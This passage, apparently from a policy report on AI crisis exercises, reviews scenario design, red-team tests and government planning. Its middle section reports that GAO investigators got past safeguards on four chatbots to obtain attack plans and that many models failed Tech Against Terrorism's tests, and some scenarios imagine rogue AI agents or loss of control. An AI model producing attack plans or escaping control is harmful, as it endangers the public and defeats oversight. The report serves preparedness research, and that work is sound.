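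Aum also provides a good opening for an exercise. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack. In the first turn, a local police commander could have a similar complaint, a sample and a religious group that says the government is persecuting it. She would have to decide whether to order an urgent test and ask for a search warrant when nobody has been hurt. Organisers should also run a version in which the group is harmless, or participants will learn that a raid is always right.

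### Does AI make terrorists more capable?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that advanced AI could lower the barriers that have kept terrorists from causing mass casualties. A group that could not recruit a leading scientist might get similar advice from an AI system.

Researchers who study terrorism pay more attention to what groups choose to do. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* observes that terrorist groups usually prefer methods that are reliable, cheap and frightening, and that guns, bombs and vehicles "remain attractive precisely because they work". It also warns against complacency. The attacks of 11 September 2001 combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism, in a way nobody had tried before.

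The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* explains why a terrorism scenario needs more than a list of an AI model's abilities. Most technologies are made for purposes other than terrorism, and terrorists discover uses that the designers never intended. What a tool can do for a group also depends partly on the people using it, so the same chatbot might be valuable to one group and useless to another.

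These positions conflict less if AI helps with ordinary weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) criticizes American AI companies for concentrating on weapons of mass destruction when terrorists kill thousands of people every year by conventional means. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, tested for this kind of misuse in spring 2026. Its investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks using explosives or attacks on the electrical grid.

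All four AI platforms that GAO tested produced attack plans in less than 12 hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO said that the details "were not novel", but that AI had done in hours what could otherwise have taken weeks or months. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators had to get past safeguards on every platform, and that they used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that a real attack would also depend on other circumstances.

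The tests therefore give more support to a scenario in which AI speeds up planning than to one in which it supplies a new weapon. The time between a person's radicalisation and an attack has also shortened over the past 25 years, and Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026), in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, think AI could shorten it further. If planning takes two days instead of six weeks, the police have much less chance of noticing it. But the group still has to buy things, travel and practise, so a designer should leave time for that. Organisers could run the same plot on a fast and a slow timetable to see which agencies can still act in time.

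Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, ran a larger set of tests of AI models' safeguards. It put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A single complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail. That is a sensible standard for safety, but failing it doesn't show that a model would be much use to a terrorist. The study found no evidence of terrorist groups using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests*.

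WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) reports that the organisation's founder, Adam Hadley, also wrote the main article in the July issue of a West Point journal, and that the article identifies significant gaps in AI safety. The article and the tests are therefore not independent warnings. On present evidence, an exercise designer could label faster planning "demonstrated in tests".

### When the target is AI

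In RAND's Societal Warfare games, AI is the target of the violence. In the scenario, a Chinese influence campaign exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and their fears about AI safety, and ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran it seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers as players.

In the *Infinite Potential* report on the games, Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) write that the players found it hard to separate protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack. If someone sets fire to a data centre after months of demonstrations, at least four explanations fit.

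| Who might have done it | What investigators would need to show | What the government might do |
|---|---|---|
| A protester who acted on impulse | No plan and no accomplices | Treat it as an ordinary crime |
| A domestic extremist group | A political aim and an organised plot | Open a terrorism investigation |
| Someone whom foreign propaganda angered | That he saw the messages and they influenced him | Prosecute him and expose the campaign |
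| An agent of a foreign state | Orders, payment or other direction | Respond to the state as well as the attacker |

The fire looks the same in all four cases, and the third is particularly hard to identify because the attacker may sincerely believe the idea was his own. Mistaking one case for another could lead to the wrong response, since players in Robot Insurgency wanted to respond very differently to terrorists than to China.

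Designers can base part of this scenario on real events. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, describes an OpenAI report on covert operations that promoted narratives about American AI, including data centres, on Beijing's behalf. But OpenAI depends on data centres, so it benefits if people believe that foreigners are stirring up opposition to them. FDD also says that politicians of both parties have proposed limits on data centres because of public worries about electricity prices and pollution, so most opponents presumably came to their views without China's encouragement.

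Some people may turn to violence without a foreign campaign. In an article on AI, grievance and political violence in the April 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI's effects on society as a whole could themselves motivate people to violence, according to WaterISAC's summary. Organisers could test how easily players suspect foreign involvement by running Societal Warfare again with the same attacks but no Chinese campaign. If players still blamed Beijing, the usual briefing would not be the only cause of their suspicion.

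RAND's players thought that hostile narratives succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the narratives are convincing. That is plausible, but the designers had decided in advance that the campaign would lead to violence, so the games could not show how often such campaigns work. The players also worried that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication from federal agencies. Everyone was playing a national official, so the obvious next step is to add roles for a governor and a local police chief.

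Arnold and colleagues recommend building the capacity for rapid attribution, preparing responses before a crisis, and treating public trust as a national security priority. The last idea is risky because a government could use it to treat critics of AI companies as security threats, which is how an authoritarian scenario might begin. The specific measures RAND suggests are less worrying. They include retraining workers and getting credible safety commitments from AI companies, which would address some of the protesters' complaints whoever was spreading them.

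A NATO exercise in 2026 used a similar mixture of threats. According to natoaktual.cz, which cites the Financial Times, a fictional country lost its electricity after a cyberattack by an authoritarian neighbour. Ukrainian officials played the attackers and posted AI-generated messages that called the government corrupt and incompetent, while offering help to people affected. The defenders answered with appeals for unity and warnings about the spread of chaos. Offering help was clever because people without electricity need practical help more than a warning about propaganda.

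### Asking insurers for the bill

RAND's players discuss how to respond to an attack on AI infrastructure but don't estimate its cost. Every year, the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate the cost of a hypothetical terrorist attack. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys several data centres in Virginia, and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider.

The request is part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002 after the attacks of 11 September. Under the programme, certain insurers must offer businesses cover against terrorism, and the government pays most of the losses above a set level. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain how the annual "data call" works:

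1. The Treasury publishes a detailed scenario, including the exact location, the kinds of buildings affected and how long the cloud service takes to recover (a week, in 2026).
2. Each insurer estimates its claims, including property damage, economic losses and disability.
3. The insurer works out how much it would pay itself and how much would fall to other insurers and the government.
4. An outside organisation combines the answers and passes them to the Treasury without the insurers' names.

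Suppose an insurer expects $500 million in claims. If it has to pay the first $100 million and the government pays 80 per cent of the rest, the government owes $320 million and the insurer $180 million. Adding up these amounts across insurers shows how much of the loss taxpayers would bear at first, though the Treasury must sometimes recover its money later through surcharges on premiums. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants cost more than $240 billion in total.

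All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 per cent of the relevant companies respond. More than 700 took part in 2017, according to one estimate, compared with 57 firms in a similar exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in 2023. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI disasters. Insurers normally estimate risk from past losses, but AI has little loss history. A set scenario avoids this problem because insurers already know how to price a power cut or a ruined building, whatever the cause. Yearly repetition would also build expertise. Carpenter and colleagues point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 but now has a private insurance market.

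The proposal accepts that AI disasters might be far larger than the attacks in the Treasury's scenarios, and that one could set off others around the world. One commenter objected that insurers had already refused to cover AI risks, and that nobody can insure what they cannot quantify. This is a stronger objection to selling insurance than to collecting estimates, since a data call doesn't oblige anyone to cover AI risks.

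They expect the discipline of underwriting to play down the least plausible catastrophes, but this is doubtful because the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack has happened. The insurers' answers therefore show how much the attack would cost, not how likely it is, and could include a very precise cost estimate for a far-fetched scenario.

The estimates would be more useful if insurers priced several versions of the same event. If they priced the cloud service recovering in a day, a week and a month, officials would see how much a faster recovery was worth. Tabletop organisers could also send insurers the outcomes of two decisions, such as shutting down a network at once or waiting until morning. Insurance claims would still leave out much of the harm, because an event such as a seizure of power could do lasting damage to a country and produce hardly any claims.

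## How does the choice of scenario change what participants conclude?

An insurer who answers the Treasury's data call can price only the attack that the Treasury describes. Participants in a tabletop exercise have more freedom, but their conclusions still depend partly on choices that the designers made beforehand:

- *Which threats to include.* If a threat is missing, nobody asks for what it would have required.
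- *Whom to name as the culprit.* Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack, and to work with China if a rogue AI agent had.
- *Which options to offer.* NTI gave participants six ways to control AI tools, and most of their advice was about controlling AI tools.
- *Whom to invite.* Participants at the workshop by Batalis and colleagues noticed a legal obstacle because some of them were policy experts.
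- *How badly the story ends.* Dark Winter's players saw a projection of a million deaths that relied on a disputed transmission rate.

Governments face the same choices when they write scenarios for national planning. The United States and Britain have left detailed records of the results.

### Twelve terrorist attacks out of fifteen

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, describing emergencies the whole country should be ready for. Twelve were terrorist attacks using nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological, explosive or cyber means. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

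GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) explains how the council chose its scenarios. The council left out emergencies if responders already had well-tested plans for them or if another scenario covered the same response. This excluded industrial accidents and floods, although floods are America's most frequent natural disaster. Officials said they were less concerned about natural disasters because they had plenty of experience and data on them. They also considered how bad each event would be, but not how likely it was.

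The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then listed the more than 1,600 tasks that the 15 scenarios would require, picked out about 300 critical ones, and derived 36 capabilities from them. GAO counted six of the 36 as specific to terrorism. The other 30, such as firefighting, evacuation, and search and rescue, would be useful in almost any disaster. GAO was slightly generous in including bomb disposal and decontamination among the 30, but 28 would remain without them. The count therefore supports only a narrower version of Mengesha and colleagues' claim that the preponderance of terrorism scenarios skewed the list.

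The skew was mostly in prevention, where all five capabilities concerned terrorism because DHS defined prevention as deterring, detecting and stopping terrorists. That definition left out work to prevent chemical leaks and dam failures. A set of AI scenarios made up mostly of attacks could have the same weakness, and would probably produce many ideas for catching attackers but few for testing a model before its release.

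Spending also favoured terrorism, but the scenarios were probably not the reason. In fiscal year 2005, Congress gave almost $2.4 billion to three grant programmes focused on terrorism and about $960 million to programmes for all hazards. GAO attributes this to legislation and a presidential directive that gave terrorism priority. Both the scenarios and the grants reflected the federal government's concern about terrorism after 2001.

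Local fire and police departments noticed the emphasis. When GAO asked, 31 of the 39 departments that answered disagreed that DHS's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards. Many preferred equipment that they could also use in ordinary emergencies, partly to keep it from "rotting on the shelf", as one official put it. These departments were not a representative sample.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast 18 days after GAO released its report on 11 August 2005. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios, so a missing scenario does not explain the government's poor response. In 2006 Congress passed a provision, now in the U.S. Code, that allows planning scenarios to reflect the relative risk of all hazards. The Congressional Research Service's *National Preparedness* describes the system that later replaced this one as also covering all hazards.

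### Britain's influenza plan

British planners chose a sensible main threat, but Hallett (2024) concludes in the Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

Before Covid-19, the government's risk assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other was an outbreak of some other new disease, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03.

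| Year of assessment | Deaths assumed from influenza | Deaths assumed from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

In 2019, planners assumed that influenza would kill 4,100 times as many people as any other new disease. They had no scenario for a non-influenza disease that could spread as widely.

The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about control. The influenza scenario ignored the effect of countermeasures because it was hard to predict, and planners came to treat the deaths as inevitable. The scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak while it was small. So neither scenario called for nationwide contact tracing, and Britain entered 2020 without a system it could expand to that scale.

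Hallett identifies reliance on a single scenario as the first of five flaws in the risk assessments. The second is that planners concentrated on coping with a disease instead of stopping its spread. The third is that they paid too little attention to how one emergency, or the response to it, can cause others. For example, the assessments did not fully examine the effects of a lockdown, which partly explains why Britain's economy shrank by 25 per cent between February and April 2020. Participants have no reason to consider those effects if their scenario doesn't include a lockdown. The remaining flaws were neglect of vulnerable people and a weak connection between the assessed risks and what the government could do about them.

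Officials had a reasonable defence. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. They relied instead on adapting general capabilities to whatever happened. Western experts had also advised that influenza was the greatest danger, and Hallett agrees that it still is.

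Some witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. Hallett disagrees, because SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. This is easier to say in hindsight, but some of the criticism predated the pandemic. A review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had warned that people might read a worst-case scenario as a prediction. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, said in 2013 and twice in 2014 that prevention was being neglected, and felt he was starting to sound like "a broken record".

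The American and British planners both used one scenario to represent others. The Homeland Security Council left out floods partly because it thought other scenarios covered the response, and British officials thought influenza would represent all pandemics well enough. This works only if the chosen scenario calls for everything that the omitted one would. An exercise designer can check by listing what responders would need in each omitted scenario and looking for anything that no included scenario requires. Such a check would have revealed the need for mass contact tracing. The British government's 2022 assessment added more general pandemic scenarios.

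### What imagining a disaster does to judgment

Scenarios can also change how likely people think an event is. In an experiment reported in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People tended to think the result they had imagined was more likely, even though they had learned nothing new about either candidate.

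Detail can have a similar effect, even on professionals. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 per cent. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations, and their average was 0.47 per cent. The second event cannot be more likely, because it includes the first. But the invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

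Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes experiments in which experts and others judged possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec. Working through detailed scenarios led them to raise their estimates for so many futures that the probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. Flexible thinkers, who are usually better forecasters, were more prone to this than people who relied on one big theory.

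The same could happen to someone who plays several AI exercises. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade. She then plays a cyber, a biological, an authoritarian and a terrorist scenario, and after each one puts the chance of that kind of catastrophe at 10 per cent. If the four don't overlap, her estimates now add up to 40 per cent, though she has seen only invented evidence.

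Paul Schoemaker, who studied scenario planning in companies, suggested in 1993 that scenarios could use one bias, the appeal of a detailed story, to reduce another, overconfidence. People are usually too sure of their forecasts, but in his experiments, business students who considered several scenarios tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities.

Tetlock and Schoemaker could both be right, because they measured different things. An official might become less sure of her main forecast and also give too much weight to each alternative. A higher estimate can also be an improvement. For example, a British official who had played out a coronavirus pandemic in 2018 would probably have come to think one more likely.

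To check whether playing through a crisis makes it seem more likely, organisers can have participants privately estimate the chances of two crises before and after the exercise, one that they will play and one that they won't. If only the estimate for the crisis they played goes up, the scenario is probably the reason. In after-action reports, organisers should be cautious about treating participants' alarm as evidence that an event is likely.

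### The 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is useful for testing how far an exercise's rules determine its lessons, because its designers have published both. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Each team plays a government or a technology company. In each turn it chooses two policy actions and decides what AI research to do, and a facilitator rules on the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

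The game's three senior facilitators each listed what they had observed, and a colleague who had not run any of the games helped them combine the lists into 12 themes. Teams often used cyberattacks to steal research, and American and Chinese companies usually sided with their own governments. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from getting there. Trouble over Taiwan or the supply of computer chips slowed AI progress without stopping it.

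Some of the other themes follow closely from the rules.

| Recurring theme | Rule or design choice that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments respond slowly and fall behind | Companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| States build up military, cyber and diplomatic power | Having this power is a way to win |
| China takes over its AI companies more easily than America does | The American team has to pass extra checks |
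| Agreements to slow down or share AI break down | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it wants to cheat |
| American elections disrupt long-term policy | An election takes place every two turns, and dice help decide it |

These rules may well be realistic. For example, American courts and legislators would probably resist an attempt to nationalise an AI company. But the designers believed this before anyone played, so the games are not independent evidence for it.

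No team ever delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many players already worried about AI risk. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where such worries are common. But the rules gave teams a reason to release, because they could win by doing so. Some teams agreed to pause development at an earlier stage, which the facilitators say often prevented a catastrophe.

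Gruetzemacher and colleagues are frank about the limits of their study:

- The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, so they may have steered the stories.
- They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.
- They shared lessons with one another during those years, so their observations are not independent.
- Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America.
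- The game left out start-ups, except as occasional shocks, although these companies were developing some of the leading AI products.

The fourth limit matters most for what the games suggest about China. The facilitators observed that China usually behaved more predictably than the United States and took AI safety at least as seriously. But most of the people playing China's leaders probably didn't know the country well. The facilitators also noticed that European and American players were less comfortable in these roles, and that even Americans found it hard to switch between presidents of different parties. Players' professions also affected their focus. Technical people concentrated on research, while people from policy or business concentrated on regulation or markets.

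The facilitators' opinions changed as well. They became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning the race if Western countries kept their autonomy. They may have learned something true about AI races. But they had also spent four years watching invented races go wrong, and Carroll's experiment suggests that this alone could have raised their estimates. Their paper gives no way to tell these explanations apart.

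In 2019 the designers biased the game towards faster AI progress than they expected, to convince players that progress might surprise them. By 2024 they thought the faster pace had been more accurate than their original expectations.

### The same deaths with four different causes

The fictional ambulance scenario, in which a cabinet decides whether to suspend an AI model, can show what happens when a designer changes only the cause. In the original, a contractor made a mistake in a software update, ambulances went to the wrong addresses and 23 people died. The update, the deaths, the roles and the government's power to suspend the model for 72 hours can all stay the same. Only the reason for the faulty update changes. At the start of the second turn, the briefer tells each group one of the following:

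- *Cyber:* a foreign state used AI agents to break into the contractor's network and corrupt the update.
- *Biological:* someone has released a pathogen made with AI's help. The contractor's testers were among the first to fall ill, so nobody checked the update.
- *Authoritarian:* officials close to the prime minister used an AI system to corrupt the update secretly, because they wanted an excuse for emergency rule.
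- *Terrorist:* a small extremist group used an open-weight model to corrupt the update, hoping to frighten people about AI in public services.

Some groups could also hear the original explanation, that it was an honest mistake, as a baseline. Nobody has run this comparison, so the conclusions in the table are predictions.

| Cause | Roles that gain influence | Powers that matter most | Likely conclusion |
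|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Head of the cyber agency, developer's chief executive | Getting into companies' networks and records | Trace attacks faster and check software suppliers |
| Biological | Health minister | Quarantine and control of hospital beds | Watch for outbreaks and keep the model running in hospitals |
| Authoritarian | Attorney general, technology minister | Refusing to approve or sign an order | Let a court or parliament review emergency powers |
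| Terrorist | Interior minister | Searches, arrests and public statements | Find the group and avoid giving it a victory |

The difference is clearest for the suspension power. After a foreign cyberattack, participants might want it to last longer than 72 hours, because investigators would need more time. If the prime minister's own allies were responsible, participants would probably want a judge to approve any suspension. Participants could therefore recommend opposite reforms to the same law after the same deaths, and a government that ran only one version of the exercise would hear only one of those recommendations.

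The cause also affects the meeting. The facilitator plays the prime minister, whom participants may stop trusting once they hear about the plot. In the terrorist version, they may resist a technically sensible suspension because it would look like surrender.

All the groups know the same things in the first turn, so any differences between their decisions come from the people or from chance. Organisers can use this to check whether the groups are comparable. If the groups that will later hear about a cyberattack are already much keener on suspension, they are not. Organisers should also give every group the same overnight events, because the original's three openings for the second turn would make it harder to see how the cause affects decisions.

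Keeping everything else the same makes each version a worse exercise. The cabinet has no foreign minister to deal with the hostile state, no police chief to pursue the extremists, and no judge or opposition leader to resist the plot. The biological version is also somewhat contrived, because a pandemic exercise would rarely begin with lost ambulances. A designer who wanted the best exercise for each threat would change the roles and the opening too, but then couldn't tell which change had affected the advice.

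Each cause is also only one example of its class. If a criminal gang rather than a foreign state had corrupted the update, participants might have recommended something quite different, though both attacks are cyber. The ratings by Mengesha and colleagues vary widely within classes, which also suggests that one example may not represent its class, though the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities.

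### Why published exercises cannot be compared this cleanly

All four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted a way to shut down particular machines and infrastructure, whereas players in the Brennan Center's games worried about how a president might use the powers he already had. Published exercises differ in far more than the threat, so this contrast does not establish that cyber scenarios make people want stronger government and authoritarian scenarios make them fear it.

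That may be true, but these exercises cannot show it.

| | Robot Insurgency | Brennan Center |
|---|---|---|
| Players' task | Advise the president | Act for the president, oppose him or stay neutral |
| Players | Mostly analysts, with some officials | Former politicians, generals, officials and civic leaders |
| Length | Two hours | Six hours |
| What decides the second half | A script | The players' moves, a controller and sometimes dice |

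Whatever the threat, people who advise a president might ask for more power, and people who oppose one might distrust that power. To test this, researchers would have to give both tasks to similar people in both kinds of scenario.

In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argue that scholars can use wargames to collect data systematically and can build experiments into them. In an experimental wargame, organisers assign groups at random to versions of a scenario that differ in one respect. They keep the briefings, roles and rules the same and decide in advance what to measure. With enough groups, random assignment should roughly balance out the differences between people, though any two groups may still differ.

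In Lin-Greenberg's experimental wargames about a military crisis, some groups learned that an opponent had shot down a crewed aircraft, and others that it had shot down a drone. The groups that lost a drone generally responded less forcefully. Because the rest of the crisis was the same, we can be much more confident that the loss of the crew explains the difference than if he had compared two unrelated games.

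Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a similar category, "alternative conditions" games, which explore how different circumstances affect decisions. They take it from the wargaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels, whose scheme also includes games for learning how experts understand a problem, finding new options, and judging players against a standard. RAND's Day After exercises mostly explore how people understand a problem, so their lack of a control group is a problem only if readers treat the results as a measurement of what the scenario caused.

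The main obstacle to experiments is the number of people they need. Suppose 30 per cent of groups would extend the suspension after an honest mistake, and 70 per cent after a foreign cyberattack. By the usual statistical standards, organisers would need about 24 groups for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large difference. Each group has six players besides the facilitator, so comparing these two versions would take 48 groups and 288 players, and running all five would take 120 groups and 720 players.

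Few organisers can recruit hundreds of senior officials, and students or junior analysts are an imperfect substitute. Organisers could collect several answers from each group by asking players to write down their advice privately before they discuss the new cause. Members of a group would still have influenced one another in the first turn, so six answers from one group provide less evidence than six from separate groups.

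At RAND's pace of 52 runs a year, comparing just two causes would take nearly a year. If RAND had split each of its nine scenarios into two versions, about three groups would have played each version, enough to suggest a difference but far too few to confirm one.

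## Which lessons hold across several scenarios?

Governments have to choose their preparations long before anyone could run experiments on that scale. They can look for preparations that would help in many different crises, so that it matters less which scenario a designer wrote. CFG, a Brussels think tank, did this for European AI policy. It described five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement, and chose twenty policies that perform well in all of them.

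Mengesha and colleagues apply the same idea to crisis response. They rate possible government actions against a library of scenarios, then let officials decide which kind of usefulness matters most.

### Rating one capability in one scenario

In this method, a capability is an action paired with a target, such as containing an AI model already in use. The rater writes down what the capability would mean in the scenario, then applies five criteria, giving reasons before scores.

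| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no (after a "no", the other answers stay blank) |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared? | Yes or no |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically replace it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it change the crisis? | 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) |
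| Externalities, or side effects (X) | How much harm would using it do? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years, or that falls on people who were in little danger) |

The answers depend on when the government acts. Raters therefore divide the scenario into points in time and look for the earliest one at which the action is needed, a well-meaning government would agree to take it, and it could reach its target. They rate effectiveness, necessity and side effects as of that moment. For deployability, they ask whether the government could carry out the action before delay makes things worse. In the ambulance scenario, for example, the need for an independent check of the model arises on Tuesday afternoon, and a fourth dispatch centre may fail overnight. The rater would ask whether the government could find qualified examiners by Tuesday evening.

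Raters also assume that whatever a capability relies on is missing and that whatever should follow it is in place. For example, when they rate the ability to trace an attack, they assume that someone can act on the result. This lets them judge each capability separately, but a country that could identify an attacker and do nothing about it may score too high.

### Two rules that rank capabilities differently

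A government still needs a rule for turning the ratings into priorities. Mengesha and colleagues write two of their rules in symbols, where *s* is a scenario, ∧ means "and", and the vertical bars mean "the number of". *S* is the scenario's severity, rated 1 (national), 2 (global catastrophe) or 3 (existential).

- *No-regret* counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, is at least partly effective and has side effects short of severe: |{*s* : A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|.
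- *Insurance* counts the scenarios in which a capability is necessary and at least partly effective, and the crisis is at least a global catastrophe: |{*s* : N ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ S ≥ 2}|.

The following ratings are invented. In the cyber scenario, AI agents outside anyone's control spread through infrastructure worldwide. The biological scenario is a pandemic that threatens human survival. In the authoritarian scenario, a president uses AI to make himself impossible to remove. In the terrorist scenario, a small group attacks several power stations. For N, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

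| Capability | Cyber (S = 2) | Biological (S = 3) | Authoritarian (S = 1) | Terrorist (S = 1) | No-regret | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact network linking agencies, courts, companies and allies | N 0, E 2, X 1 | N 0, E 2, X 1 | N 0, E 2, X 1 | N 0, E 2, X 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Rapid independent investigation | N 1, E 2, X 1 | N 0, E 1, X 1 | N 0, E 2, X 1 | N 1, E 3, X 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Emergency closure of transport and data networks | N 1, E 3, X 3 | N 1, E 2, X 2 | Not applicable | N 0, E 1, X 3 | 1 | 2 |

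The two rules rank the contact network and emergency closures in opposite orders. The contact network helps a little in every scenario, but it has no value as insurance because officials could manage without it. Emergency closures are often useless or too harmful, but nothing could replace them in the two worst crises.

The insurance rule doesn't count side effects, so closing the data networks in the cyber scenario scores in full despite the severe harm it does. That may be reasonable when the alternative is a global catastrophe, but ministers should know that the score excludes this harm. Neither rule uses the deployable test, so a government could spend money on something it might have improvised. It could avoid this by applying the rules only to capabilities that fail that test.

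The "not applicable" cell is a more serious problem. The method records no harm from network closures in the authoritarian scenario because the crisis creates no need for them, but the president could close the networks to stop his opponents from organising. The method also assumes that the government is acting in good faith, which may not be true in an authoritarian scenario. Raters could add a separate score for the damage a capability would do if someone misused it.

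Simple counting also makes the results depend on the mix of scenarios. If the library had three more pandemics with the same ratings, closures would overtake investigation under the no-regret rule, by 4 to 3. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this. They don't weight scenarios by likelihood, because that would bring back the predictions they are trying to avoid, but this means each type of scenario counts in proportion to how many the library contains.

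### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues' pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. They say they ran out of person-hours, and they describe the results as illustrative. Covering all 65 capabilities across 28 scenarios would mean 1,820 pairs, each needing up to five answers. The team also tried using language models to produce ratings from the written assessments, which could save time if the models' ratings matched those of experts.

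They compared five rules. Besides no-regret, these were a stricter form of insurance that counts only existential scenarios, and rules that counted:

- only decisive effects (E = 3), with side effects short of severe
- only capabilities whose use costs nothing but money and effort (X = 1)
- capabilities without a substitute, however severe the crisis

Coordination was useful in most scenarios, but it seldom changed the outcome by itself. "Institutional mobilisation" and "international joint action" ranked at or near the top under every rule except the one for decisive effects. Institutional mobilisation met that test in only 4 per cent of the 28 scenarios (about one). Containing a deployed AI model met it in 32 per cent (about nine), the highest share of any capability.

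Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government might be able to start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. They suggest naming lead institutions in advance and checking which trusted contacts it already has among AI developers, suppliers and allies. Both steps are inexpensive and seem sensible, but the agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five accept partial effectiveness and mostly count overlapping sets of ratings. The fifth rule, which uses a different standard of effectiveness, gave a different ranking. Broad capabilities also have an advantage, since almost any crisis gives a government some reason to mobilise its institutions.

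Another result casts doubt on ranking capabilities one at a time. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were rated both useful and impossible to replace. The team concludes that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". If so, buying the top three items on the list would gain a government very little against that threat. But one or two raters made these judgments about a kind of crisis that has never happened, and a real response would probably depend less on having every capability.

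### Would separate scenarios still make sense?

Mengesha and colleagues counted the irreplaceable capabilities in each pilot scenario and found that the counts varied about as much within a threat class as between classes. This is the pilot's most awkward result for planners who write one scenario per class. If the result held, a planner who knew only that a crisis was "biological" could predict little about how much it would demand of the government. Four exercises, one for each class, might test no wider a range of demands than four carefully chosen exercises on a single threat. The planner would do better to vary who has access to the AI, whether anyone intends the harm and whether a person has to approve the decisive step.

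It is too early to abandon the classes, for two reasons. The team deliberately chose scenarios that differed as much as possible within each class, so some of the variation comes from the sampling. The measure also counts irreplaceable capabilities without comparing them. A cyber scenario and a biological one could each need five and have none in common, so a government ready for one could lack all five that the other needs.

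The classes also differed in how much a government could improvise. The team calculated the gap between what the scenarios called for and what a competent government could do without preparing. It was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for power concentration, but only 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber, where existing health and cybersecurity institutions could apparently handle part of the response. If a fuller study confirmed these figures, they would be a reason to spend more preparation time on loss of control and power concentration, which have fewer institutions ready to respond.

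Separate scenarios would also keep their practical advantages, because doctors and network engineers have different powers and work at different speeds. But using only one scenario and one playbook for each class of threat would be hard to defend.

### What RAND's players keep asking for

RAND looks for common lessons by comparing what players asked for in many games. Its loss-of-control synthesis covers 26 games across five scenarios: energy in Europe, energy in Korea, Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. It lists the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players thought necessary in a period when public legitimacy, the economy and technical control might all collapse. The European synthesis uses the same three headings for 17 games that took place in Europe or had European scenarios, which RAND ran between October 2025 and February 2026.

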